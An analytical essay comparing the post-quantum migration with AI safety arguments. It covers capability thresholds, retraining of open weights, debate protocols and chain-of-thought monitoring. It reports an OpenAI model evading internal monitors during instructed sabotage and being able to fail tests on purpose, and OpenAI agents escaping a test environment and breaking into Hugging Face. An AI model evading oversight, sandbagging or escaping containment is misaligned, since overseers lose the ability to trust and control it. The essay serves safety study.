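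In November 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, below its High threshold in cybersecurity but expected its models to cross it soon. It also rated the successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding useful flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI tests for each skill. A model that fails any test is below High, but passing all three doesn't prove that a model has reached High, because the tests are easier than attacks on well-defended targets. OpenAI's emulated network, for example, has no defenders who might spot the intruder. Every earlier model had failed at least one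 test. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer show that the model was below High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The two models differed little on some tests. OpenAI considered GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to be rated High. On the consistency test, in which a model must exploit known flaws in web applications, it scored 87 percent and the newer model scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. The two models did equally well on the professional capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but any threshold can separate two quite similar models.

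Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the model on social media as the first that "hits 'high'", which is more definite than OpenAI's own document. But *Model Evaluation*, by Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, calls the classification a conservative posture and reports that the model completed none of the scenarios in a harder benchmark. OpenAI gave up its inability claim before anyone had shown it to be false. If this was a mistake, it was a safer one than keeping the claim after it had stopped being true.

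OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the next threshold, Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Some of that work had therefore been going on under weaker controls, with a model that may already have reached the threshold.

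By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, based on evidence described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

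In less than seven months, OpenAI went from a model that it could no longer place below High to one that it placed at Critical. Its tests detected both crossings before it released the model concerned. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra on 3 September rested on safeguards and on the model's good behaviour. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers of protection for the rest.

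A model below a threshold can still do damage. In July, before OpenAI had classed any model as Critical, its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI says Astra was not among them. The thresholds describe particular kinds of severe harm, so an argument that a model is below one of them does not rule out other harms.

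### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic still makes an inability claim about its strongest models. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers models that could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

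Anthropic had already expressed uncertainty in June, when it released Mythos 5 and said the same judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Opus 5, a less capable model from July, between the two thresholds.

By November Mythos 5.2 was still officially below CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of an exercise in which Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in another, thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent model. But no report in the series has scored more than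 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents in detail, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would put a model above it, and he doubts that the method will detect a crossing in advance. In an outside review, MCNAIR notes that the judgement on Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on exercises with people. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May, several models earlier.

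Anthropic has also changed the wording of the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the company's policies, CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but a model that makes experts much faster without replacing them is clearly below the new threshold and less clearly below the old one. The developer defines C, can revise it, and decides which systems belong to it, whereas C in a theorem has a fixed mathematical definition.

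OpenAI and Anthropic also treat doubt differently. OpenAI moved its models up a level as soon as it could not rule out the higher one, whereas Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 at the lower level although it was unsure. The subject matter partly explains this. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model can break into a real browser, but nobody can ethically check whether a model can design a working weapon. A claim that a model cannot design one is therefore harder to refute, and it would be harder to notice if the claim failed. Anthropic does not depend on this claim alone, since it added biological safeguards to the general release of Mythos 5.1, which it named Fable 5.1. Its August *Risk Report* also lists, among the limits of its analysis, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

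### An attacker who retrains the model

Safeguards matter less when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing requests and to become better at harmful tasks. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to do this themselves, as a well-equipped attacker would (Wallace, Watkins et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

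The team imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant data and a large computing budget. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The model practised tasks relevant to creating biological threats while browsing the web, and trained for cybersecurity on capture-the-flag exercises.

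The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI made available only through its own servers and had rated below High in both fields. The retrained model may have been slightly more capable in biology than models whose weights were already public, but it did not advance much beyond them. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

As a conditional guarantee, the argument is roughly:

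> An attacker with no more skill, data or computing power than OpenAI's team cannot retrain the published weights to reach High, provided that no better or more efficient training method exists and that the tests measure the abilities that matter.

The study's bound on the attacker was high for 2025, since few criminal groups could have matched OpenAI's equipment or its knowledge of how to train its own models. But attackers can take as long as they like, and the bound stays fixed while the field advances. Someone who retrains gpt-oss today can use methods published since the study and train the model on the output of stronger ones. OpenAI measured the bound once, before publication, and could repeat the measurement with newer methods. If the result were worse, it could not recall the weights. As Goemans and colleagues note, nobody can effectively take an open model offline, because others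 can copy and redistribute it. An attacker can also retrain the model on private computers, so the first sign that someone had passed the bound might be an attack.

The comparison with other public models suggests that the release added little to what attackers could already do, which is relevant to OpenAI's decision. But it does not show how dangerous the existing models are, and each developer who later publishes a slightly better model can make the same argument.

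### Protocols that hold against any prover

Other arguments depend on how capable the AI system is relative to whoever checks its answers. Theorists study an idealized version, in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* that a statement is true. A protocol is *sound* if the prover almost always fails to convince the verifier of a false statement. Some protocols are sound however much computing power the prover has, while others are sound only if the prover cannot solve some hard problem.

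Suppose the prover claims that two network diagrams differ no matter how their points are relabeled. The verifier secretly picks one of the diagrams at random, scrambles its labels and asks which one it was. If the diagrams differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they match, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Theorists call this kind of protocol an *interactive proof*.

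Cryptographers reserve the word *argument* for a protocol that is sound only against bounded provers. Joe Kilian described a famous one in 1992. The prover writes out a long proof in a format that spreads any mistake across the whole text, so the verifier can catch it by checking a few places at random. The prover first sends the verifier the root of a hash tree built from the text, as in Merkle tree certificates, and then backs up each answer with the neighbouring hashes. This is meant to stop the prover from inventing an answer after hearing which place the verifier wants to see.

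This saves the verifier from reading the proof. But a prover who can find collisions in the hash function can prepare several versions of a passage and reveal whichever one suits the question. The verifier would see correct hashes and a plausible answer, and couldn't tell that the protocol had stopped working.

### AI safety via debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes that two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person decides who wins. Someone who could not find the flaw in a long argument might still recognize it once an opponent pointed it out. In a first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs took turns choosing the pixels, one of them arguing for a wrong digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

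In the theory, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time takes the place of the human judge. With one adviser, this judge can settle questions whose answers have a short proof it can check. With two debaters taking turns, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the first. It includes working out who wins from a given position in many board games, where the players must consider every reply to every move.

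The debate theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly. Its guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, but only if the honest debater has unlimited power too, because finding the right reply can take exponentially many steps. No AI system that anyone can build has that much computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), removes this requirement for some questions. In the simplest version, one debater writes out a calculation of, say, a million steps, a few of which may require human judgement. The other debater repeats the calculation and points to the first wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it with about as much work as the calculation itself. A dishonest debater therefore gains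 nothing by spending exponentially longer looking for a deceptive answer.

The restriction is that the honest debater must be able to carry out the whole calculation. Many questions have no known calculation of this kind, and people settle them by breaking them into parts and judging each part. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this method with what they called an obfuscated argument.

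Factoring provides an illustration. A dishonest debater claims that a 2,048-bit number N is prime. It divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. The honest debater can run a quick test which shows that N is not prime but does not reveal a factor. It therefore knows that at least one of the thousand claims is false but cannot say which one without factoring N. If it has to pick one to challenge, it will almost certainly pick a true one and lose. (In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but most questions have no such shortcut.)

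Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which gives the two sides different roles:

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that smaller claim, until it is simple enough for the judge.

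In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9 percent. Together, these probabilities imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to defeat the claim that N is prime. The estimator can win without knowing where the error is, as long as the prover cannot show that any of the probabilities is clearly wrong.

That is why this theorem needs a bound on the prover. An honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can beat a much stronger one. The theorem also requires *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities are slightly off. The argument about N is unstable because lowering the probability for each range from 100 to 99.9 percent is enough to change the conclusion from prime to composite, so an honest prover could not use it to defend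 a true claim either.

| Theorem | Honest debater needs | Dishonest debater may have | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 2018 | unlimited computing power | unlimited computing power | both sides play perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | polynomial time | exponential time | the honest side can carry out the whole calculation |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | about as much as its opponent | about as much as the honest side | a stable argument exists |

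In these terms, doubly-efficient debate resembles an interactive proof, and prover-estimator debate is closer to Kilian's protocol, since its guarantee depends on limits to what the other side can compute. The 2025 theorem covers more of the questions people would want to ask an AI system, but it does so by assuming a bounded adversary.

Developers could keep the debaters evenly matched by using two copies of one model. Even then, the theorems do not show that training would produce a debater that follows the honest strategy, or that human judges would decide the final points correctly. A judge who hears a persuasive case and no good reply cannot tell whether the case is true or the opponent was too weak to answer it.

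The checker's relative strength also matters outside debates. Theorists have proved that, under common cryptographic assumptions, a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot block every harmful request.

### Relying on readable reasoning

Most leading models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Developers monitor this text, known as the *chain of thought*, for signs that a model intends something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) examines this practice. Its authors, about forty in all, come from AI companies, universities and safety organizations.

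The practice relies on a limit in how the models work. A language model of the usual design passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the intermediate results have to go into the text, where the model can read them back. In the same way, most people can multiply two small numbers in their heads but need paper for two ten-digit ones, and anyone who sees the paper can follow the calculation. The argument for monitoring is then:

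> If a system cannot plan serious harm without writing down its reasoning, a monitor will probably detect the plan, provided the text stays readable and reflects the reasoning that produces the system's actions.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile. Models may become able to do harder tasks without writing anything down. Training that rewards only correct answers may let their reasoning drift away from normal language, and training that penalizes suspicious reasoning may teach models to leave it out. Developers may also adopt new designs that do not reason in words. They recommend that developers measure how well they can monitor each model and consider the result when deciding whether to release it.

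OpenAI published such a measurement for Astra and found it harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' explanation, but it also means the protection will shrink if future models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

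OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation with over 54,000 programming tasks. This drop is encouraging unless the flags depend on what the model writes in its chain of thought, in which case part of it could come from Astra revealing less.

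The developer can detect that this bound is weakening, as OpenAI did, by giving a model tasks where the testers already know what it is trying to do. Ordinary monitoring is less informative because it raises few alarms both when a model behaves well and when it no longer writes down its plans. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers stay below a common capability limit until they reach a milestone such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

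## Where does the comparison with AI safety hold, and where does it fail?

Anyone who treats the post-quantum migration as a precedent for AI safety relies on an argument roughly like this:

A guarantee covers only the attackers in its adversary model, and attackers can become capable enough to leave that model even if the proof is correct. AI safety arguments also assume limits on what an attacker, or the AI system itself, can do. Because AI capability is growing, those arguments will lapse unless someone renews them.

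The premises are mostly true, but they support a weaker conclusion than the one on the last line.

### Testing the argument

A guarantee covers only the adversaries assumed in its proof and leaves open what others could do. When it lapses, people lose one reason to expect safety, but they may have others. The original guarantees for both RSA and symmetric ciphers did not cover quantum attackers, yet a 256-bit symmetric key is still far too long for those attackers to find by search. Similarly, an AI model that has become able to carry out serious cyberattacks may still refuse to, or its developer's safeguards may stop it.

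Shor's algorithm shows that a security proof can stay correct while attackers gain abilities that its assumptions exclude. But most AI safety arguments contain no proof. Testers try a model on a sample of tasks and infer that it cannot do something dangerous. This inference can be wrong even if nobody's capability has grown, for instance because the testers chose the wrong tasks. While people who relied on Rabin's scheme could trust the derivation and worry only about its assumptions, people who rely on an inability argument also have to worry about whether the inference is sound.

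Most growth in AI capability also looks more like the gradual progress that broke RSA-129 than like Shor's algorithm. GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, did only slightly better than its predecessor on some of the tests. Gradual growth is easier to track, but RSA's users could also respond to it by using longer keys, which added far more work for attackers than for users. AI developers have no equivalent remedy. They can keep a model below a threshold by making it weaker, but that usually makes it less useful too.

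Many AI safety arguments assume limits on capability, though some do not. Doubly-efficient debate is meant to work even if the dishonest side has exponentially more computing power. An argument that a system has no wish to cause harm requires no stated assumption about its capability. But testers usually judge a system's motives from its behaviour, and good behaviour in a test is convincing only if the system can't recognize the test and act differently in it. The evidence for such an argument can therefore depend on a capability limit that the argument itself leaves out.

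Newer AI models are more capable than older ones, but each new model needs its own safety argument. The argument for an existing model, whose weights stay the same unless someone retrains it, lapses if people find better tools for it, better ways to retrain it or new ways to misuse it. If the developer leaves a wide safety margin and retires the model after a year, the argument may never lapse.

The conclusion that these arguments *will* lapse therefore requires a further premise, that capability will reach the assumed limit while people still depend on that limit. This has already happened with OpenAI's models in cybersecurity, but it is less clear for novel biological weapons.

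Even without a forecast, the first three premises support the conclusion that an AI safety argument can stop protecting people before anyone finds a mistake in it. Developers who rely on one have to keep checking whether its limits still hold. They also can't count on renewing it, because repeating the tests renews an inability argument only while the system keeps failing them. Once it passes, the developer needs a different kind of argument, much as RSA's users needed a different hard problem.

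### Released weights and recorded ciphertext

The comparison holds best where exposure can't be reversed. A bank that adopts post-quantum encryption can't protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already copied, and a developer that publishes a model's weights has a similar problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer hosting its own model can monitor use, limit requests, update safeguards, investigate abuse and cut off access. The developer can do none of this with copies that others download. Other people can retrain those copies, combine them with other models, connect them to tools and pass them on without the developer knowing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that what the developer does before release therefore matters more.

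Copied ciphertext and copied model weights may both cause harm years later, when somebody else's progress makes the copy more useful. That progress would be a large quantum computer for ciphertext, and could be a better training method, a new source of data or better scaffolding for weights.

Removing a model's safeguards is already easy. Researchers have tried to build open models that resist harmful retraining, but a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that retraining on fewer than 100 examples could undo these protections. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they adapt the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones, whose owners would notice the same probing on their own servers.

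Safeguards are easy to remove because they seem to cover dangerous abilities without deleting them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can do, and that a little more training revives the hidden ability. In this respect weights resemble ciphertext, since the dangerous content is already there and the attacker uncovers it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, so that there would be less to revive. Their models resisted harmful retraining much better, but they could still use such material if it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could restore some of what the filtering removed.

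There is less evidence on how far later methods can raise a model above its original abilities. The best public measurement is still OpenAI's attempt to retrain gpt-oss, which improved the model most in biology but used only 2025 methods. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models might reach OpenAI's High threshold.

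*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss, an open model, scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, so a small improvement would close the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open models less than a year behind closed ones and found the gap shrinking. If that still holds and applies to hacking, then by the autumn of 2027 anyone may be able to download a model with the abilities that OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026.

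*Beyond the Binary* argues that the lack of any catastrophe involving open models so far should not be taken as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but weak, because nobody can monitor how people use private copies, and the models released so far were less capable than those to come.

Open model weights differ from recorded ciphertext in several ways. A recorded message has fixed contents, which limit the damage it can do and usually become less sensitive with age. Weights have no such fixed limit, because what people can do with them depends on the tools available. But an attacker in 2030 will have little use for gpt-oss if much better models are free to download, whereas leaks of other patients' medical records do not make one patient's record less sensitive. An old release can therefore add less and less danger even as the total danger from open models grows.

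Defenders can also act after a model's weights are released, by protecting whatever the model might be used to attack. Suppose new tools will let a released model exploit a common type of software flaw in three years. If the software's owners fix those flaws within two years, the release does no harm of this kind. If they take five, attackers have two years to exploit them. Mosca's inequality includes no such option for recorded traffic, because nothing the hospital does later can make an old medical record harmless.

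### Why AI is the harder case

Shor's paper publicly identified the vulnerable problems thirty years before the first replacement standards, and any competent reader could check its argument without a quantum computer. By contrast, no theorem predicts which dangerous abilities a training run will produce. OpenAI learned that Astra might have reached Critical only by testing it, and the public had to take the company's word for most of the evidence.

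Cryptographers also had other schemes to switch to. When a model becomes too capable for its developer to argue that it can't cause harm, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on evidence that the model behaves well, as OpenAI did with Astra. Neither has nearly as strong a record of surviving attack as the alternative cryptographic schemes.

The vulnerable part was also easy to isolate in the post-quantum migration. A browser maker can replace the key exchange without changing the rest of the browser, but a language model has no separate component for writing attacks, and its ability to exploit software flaws overlaps with its ability to fix them. Researchers can edit models to some extent, for example by recording how training on a task changes the weights and subtracting that change to make a model worse at the task. But if fine-tuning often hides an ability that later training can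 revive, a low score after such an edit doesn't prove that the ability is gone.

AI safety has a further difficulty with no counterpart in cryptography. A cipher has no stake in the outcome and responds the same way to a tester as to a thief. Cryptographers have misjudged how hard a problem was, but never because a cipher behaved differently under test to mislead them. An AI system may be both the subject of the safety argument and the adversary that the argument has to rule out, and it may be able to influence the evidence. Astra's ability to fail tests on purpose is an early example.

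This matters because many AI safety researchers worry that some mistakes with very capable systems would leave nobody able to correct them. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes one version of the challenge. Even if an AI system is not faking good behaviour, its motivations have to carry over safely to the first situation in which it really could do great harm.

The post-quantum migration is not an example of people getting something right on the first try. RSA and elliptic curves were the first attempt, and Shor's algorithm breaks both. The replacements then went through years of trial and error, in which researchers broke Rainbow and SIKE and programmers repeatedly had to patch ML-KEM implementations. There is no second attempt for traffic that attackers have already recorded, and the migration comes too late for any of that data that must still be secret when quantum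 computers can break the encryption. The precedent is encouraging about recovering from a failed guarantee when people have warning, alternatives and time, but much less encouraging about getting something right the first time.

### Why AI may be the easier case

Cryptographers have no influence over what attackers want, so they have to assume that somebody wants to read the message. AI developers have some influence over what their systems try to do, since they choose the training data and decide which behaviour to reward. If they succeed in training a system that does not try to cause harm, they don't have to outwit it. They still have to guard against people who misuse the system, because those people are adversaries in the ordinary sense.

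Developers can also measure the capability they are worried about before they release a model. Nobody can test an RSA key against a large quantum computer, so cryptographers have had to argue for decades about a machine that doesn't exist. OpenAI could watch Astra break out of a hardened browser in its own laboratory. How much such a test reveals depends on the effort put into it, as Anthropic's work on AES showed, but a developer can repeat the test whenever the model or the tools around it change.

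Finally, more capable AI helps defenders as well as attackers. A quantum computer can't help people still using RSA make it safe again, but a model that finds software flaws can find them for the software's owner before an attacker does. HAWK's designers, for instance, learned of Anthropic's attack before anyone depended on the scheme. The AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that people who imagine an all-powerful attacker tend to forget that defenders benefit too. Security depends on how attack and defence compare, and on which is improving faster.

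The result of that comparison will probably vary by field. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, while the owner of an old industrial controller may have no way to install one. A defence against a new pathogen would take longer to develop and distribute than a software patch, even with help from AI. Defenders will benefit most where they can make changes quickly, which is largely where the post-quantum migration has also gone fastest.

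### The dispute over the security mindset

People in AI safety have long disagreed about whether computer security is a good model for their field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for it in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist.

The expert asks the philanthropist to imagine a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which has about 10^2400 possible values. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Someone who tried a billion random inputs every second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might find one in an afternoon. Yudkowsky argues that search matters more than hostility. Any process that selects strongly for unusual outcomes can reach states the designer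 never considered, and he thinks a very capable AI system would be such a process.

He distinguishes two ways of responding. Suppose a website keeps its users' passwords in a file. Someone with what he calls ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. Someone with the deeper skill asks why the website stores passwords at all, and stores only a one-way hash of each. The website can still check a password by hashing it, but a thief who reads the file does not get the passwords. The deeper approach removes the assumption that nobody can read the file, rather than only defending it.

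The forum entry *Security mindset* says that a good argument has few assumptions, each of them very certain, and leads to a meaningful guarantee. If an argument needs ten independent assumptions and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is about 60 percent. With three independent assumptions at 99 percent, it is about 97 percent. The inability arguments that AI companies use look more like the argument with ten assumptions.

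Yudkowsky also suggests writing assumptions down as plain facts. Instead of "nobody can guess the password", one might write that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, meaning about 10^15 equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. The limit on guesses holds if the login page rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. These conditions allow about 780 billion guesses, so the attacker has less than one chance in a thousand of guessing the password.

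But a thief who has stolen the file of hashes can test guesses on a private computer. At a billion guesses per second, testing a trillion takes about 17 minutes, and testing all the possibilities takes about 13 days. Everything on the list is still true of the login page, but the thief no longer uses it. Hashing replaced the assumption that nobody can read the file with an assumption about how fast an attacker can compute. Yudkowsky recognizes that hashes can fail and recommends keeping the file protected as a second line of defence. So even his example of a deep solution is secure only against an attacker with limited computing power.

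For AI, Yudkowsky wants something stronger. He argues that if a system would hurt people as soon as it became powerful enough, its designers have built something that is already trying to hurt people and fails only because it lacks the capability, and that they should build a different system. Elsewhere he proposes asking whether an AI would still be safe if it knew everything and could do anything. By this standard, an inability argument can be at most a backup. This is like demanding information-theoretic security, which the one-time pad provides, but almost nobody uses the one-time pad because it is so inconvenient. Nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent for AI, so a developer who accepted Yudkowsky's standard would have to stop.

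In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with security. He points out that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a cryptographic protocol. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model, or double its size without adjusting much else, and it often still works. His main objection is that training has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time, nothing in the training process will adapt to defeat it.

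Pope accepts that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would be an adversary, and that users who try to bypass a model's safety training already are. But he denies that the mere possibility of a hostile system means that current research on training is adversarial. He also thinks it unreasonable to require values that survive every possible input. Extreme pain or exhaustion can make a decent person behave badly, and what matters is that decent people try to avoid such situations. An AI system could also avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

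His critics reply that even a neutral training process may find something that is not neutral, because it searches for whatever scores well. Researchers therefore need the security mindset when they choose what to reward. The forum post *Where does adversarial pressure come from* argues more generally that a safety assumption puts people in danger only if it is false, and that AI developers build systems whose first task is to learn what is true and false. For example, developers might delete everything about a dangerous subject from the training data, but the gap could be enough of a hint for a very capable learner.

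This answer explains how a system might discover that a safety assumption is false, but not why it would exploit the discovery, which also depends on what the system is trying to do. Events since 2023 have partly filled that gap. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, though nobody had trained them to be hostile to the company. Pope's argument was more persuasive about the chatbots of 2023 than it is about agents that work towards a goal for hours. He may still be right about the training process, and his 99 percent would be a remarkable achievement if developers could also identify the failures.

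Hendrycks and Woodside object instead to the hope that AI safety could rest on theory as cryptography does. They describe deep learning as an engineering science, in which people make progress by trying things and explanations come later, if at all. Their cautionary example is computer vision, which many able researchers spent years treating as applied mathematics, but which advanced mainly when others trained large networks on large collections of images. They also point out that security professionals make attacks harder step by step rather than wait for airtight guarantees. Even RSA rests on the observation that nobody has found a fast way to factor large numbers.

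One reader replied that cryptography had benefited greatly from aiming at rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. The two agreed but said that security also depends on things the proofs don't cover, such as keeping private keys private, and that theory has so far been less useful in deep learning. The history of the migration supports both sides. In 1994, people could have learned of the threat from Shor's algorithm only through theory, because they had no quantum computer to experiment on. But the proofs did not reveal the timing leaks in ML-KEM's software, which people could find by testing real programs.

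*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a broader complaint, that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue with parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a commercial interest in the question, as founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI. But their complaint would be fair against anyone who cited the fall of RSA as evidence that AI systems will turn hostile. The argument about lapsing guarantees relies on cryptography only to show that a correct proof can stop protecting the people who rely on it. Developers can find out whether a particular AI safety argument has lapsed only by studying the system, the tools people use with it and the people who might misuse it.

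## How can a safety argument allow for capability growth?

Cryptographers expect attackers to improve, and they plan for this in four ways. They state how strong an attacker a scheme should withstand and until what date. They choose longer keys than today's attacks require. They combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. Where practical, they use guarantees that hold against unlimited computing power. AI developers can try all four, but each is harder to apply to an AI system than to a cipher.

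### Deciding when an argument expires

NIST has set an end date for RSA, but AI safety arguments rarely have one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the context in which the system is deployed. The argument should therefore expire when that context changes, so someone has to monitor the context for changes.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, proposes software that would do some of the noticing. The idea comes from the makers of self-driving cars:

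1. The developer writes the safety case in a form that a computer can process, with each claim linked to its evidence.
2. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims and sets a limit for each indicator.
3. When an indicator passes its limit, the software marks the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to repair the argument or withdraw the system.

Cârlan and colleagues try this method on an inability argument about cyberattacks. One indicator might be how often non-experts succeed at hacking exercises when they use the model. The method helps only with changes that someone thought to measure. Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the original argument still has to be correct.

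Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", but earlier versions required new tests after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

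OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start the procedure for pausing every run that relies on it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not the use of the finished model.

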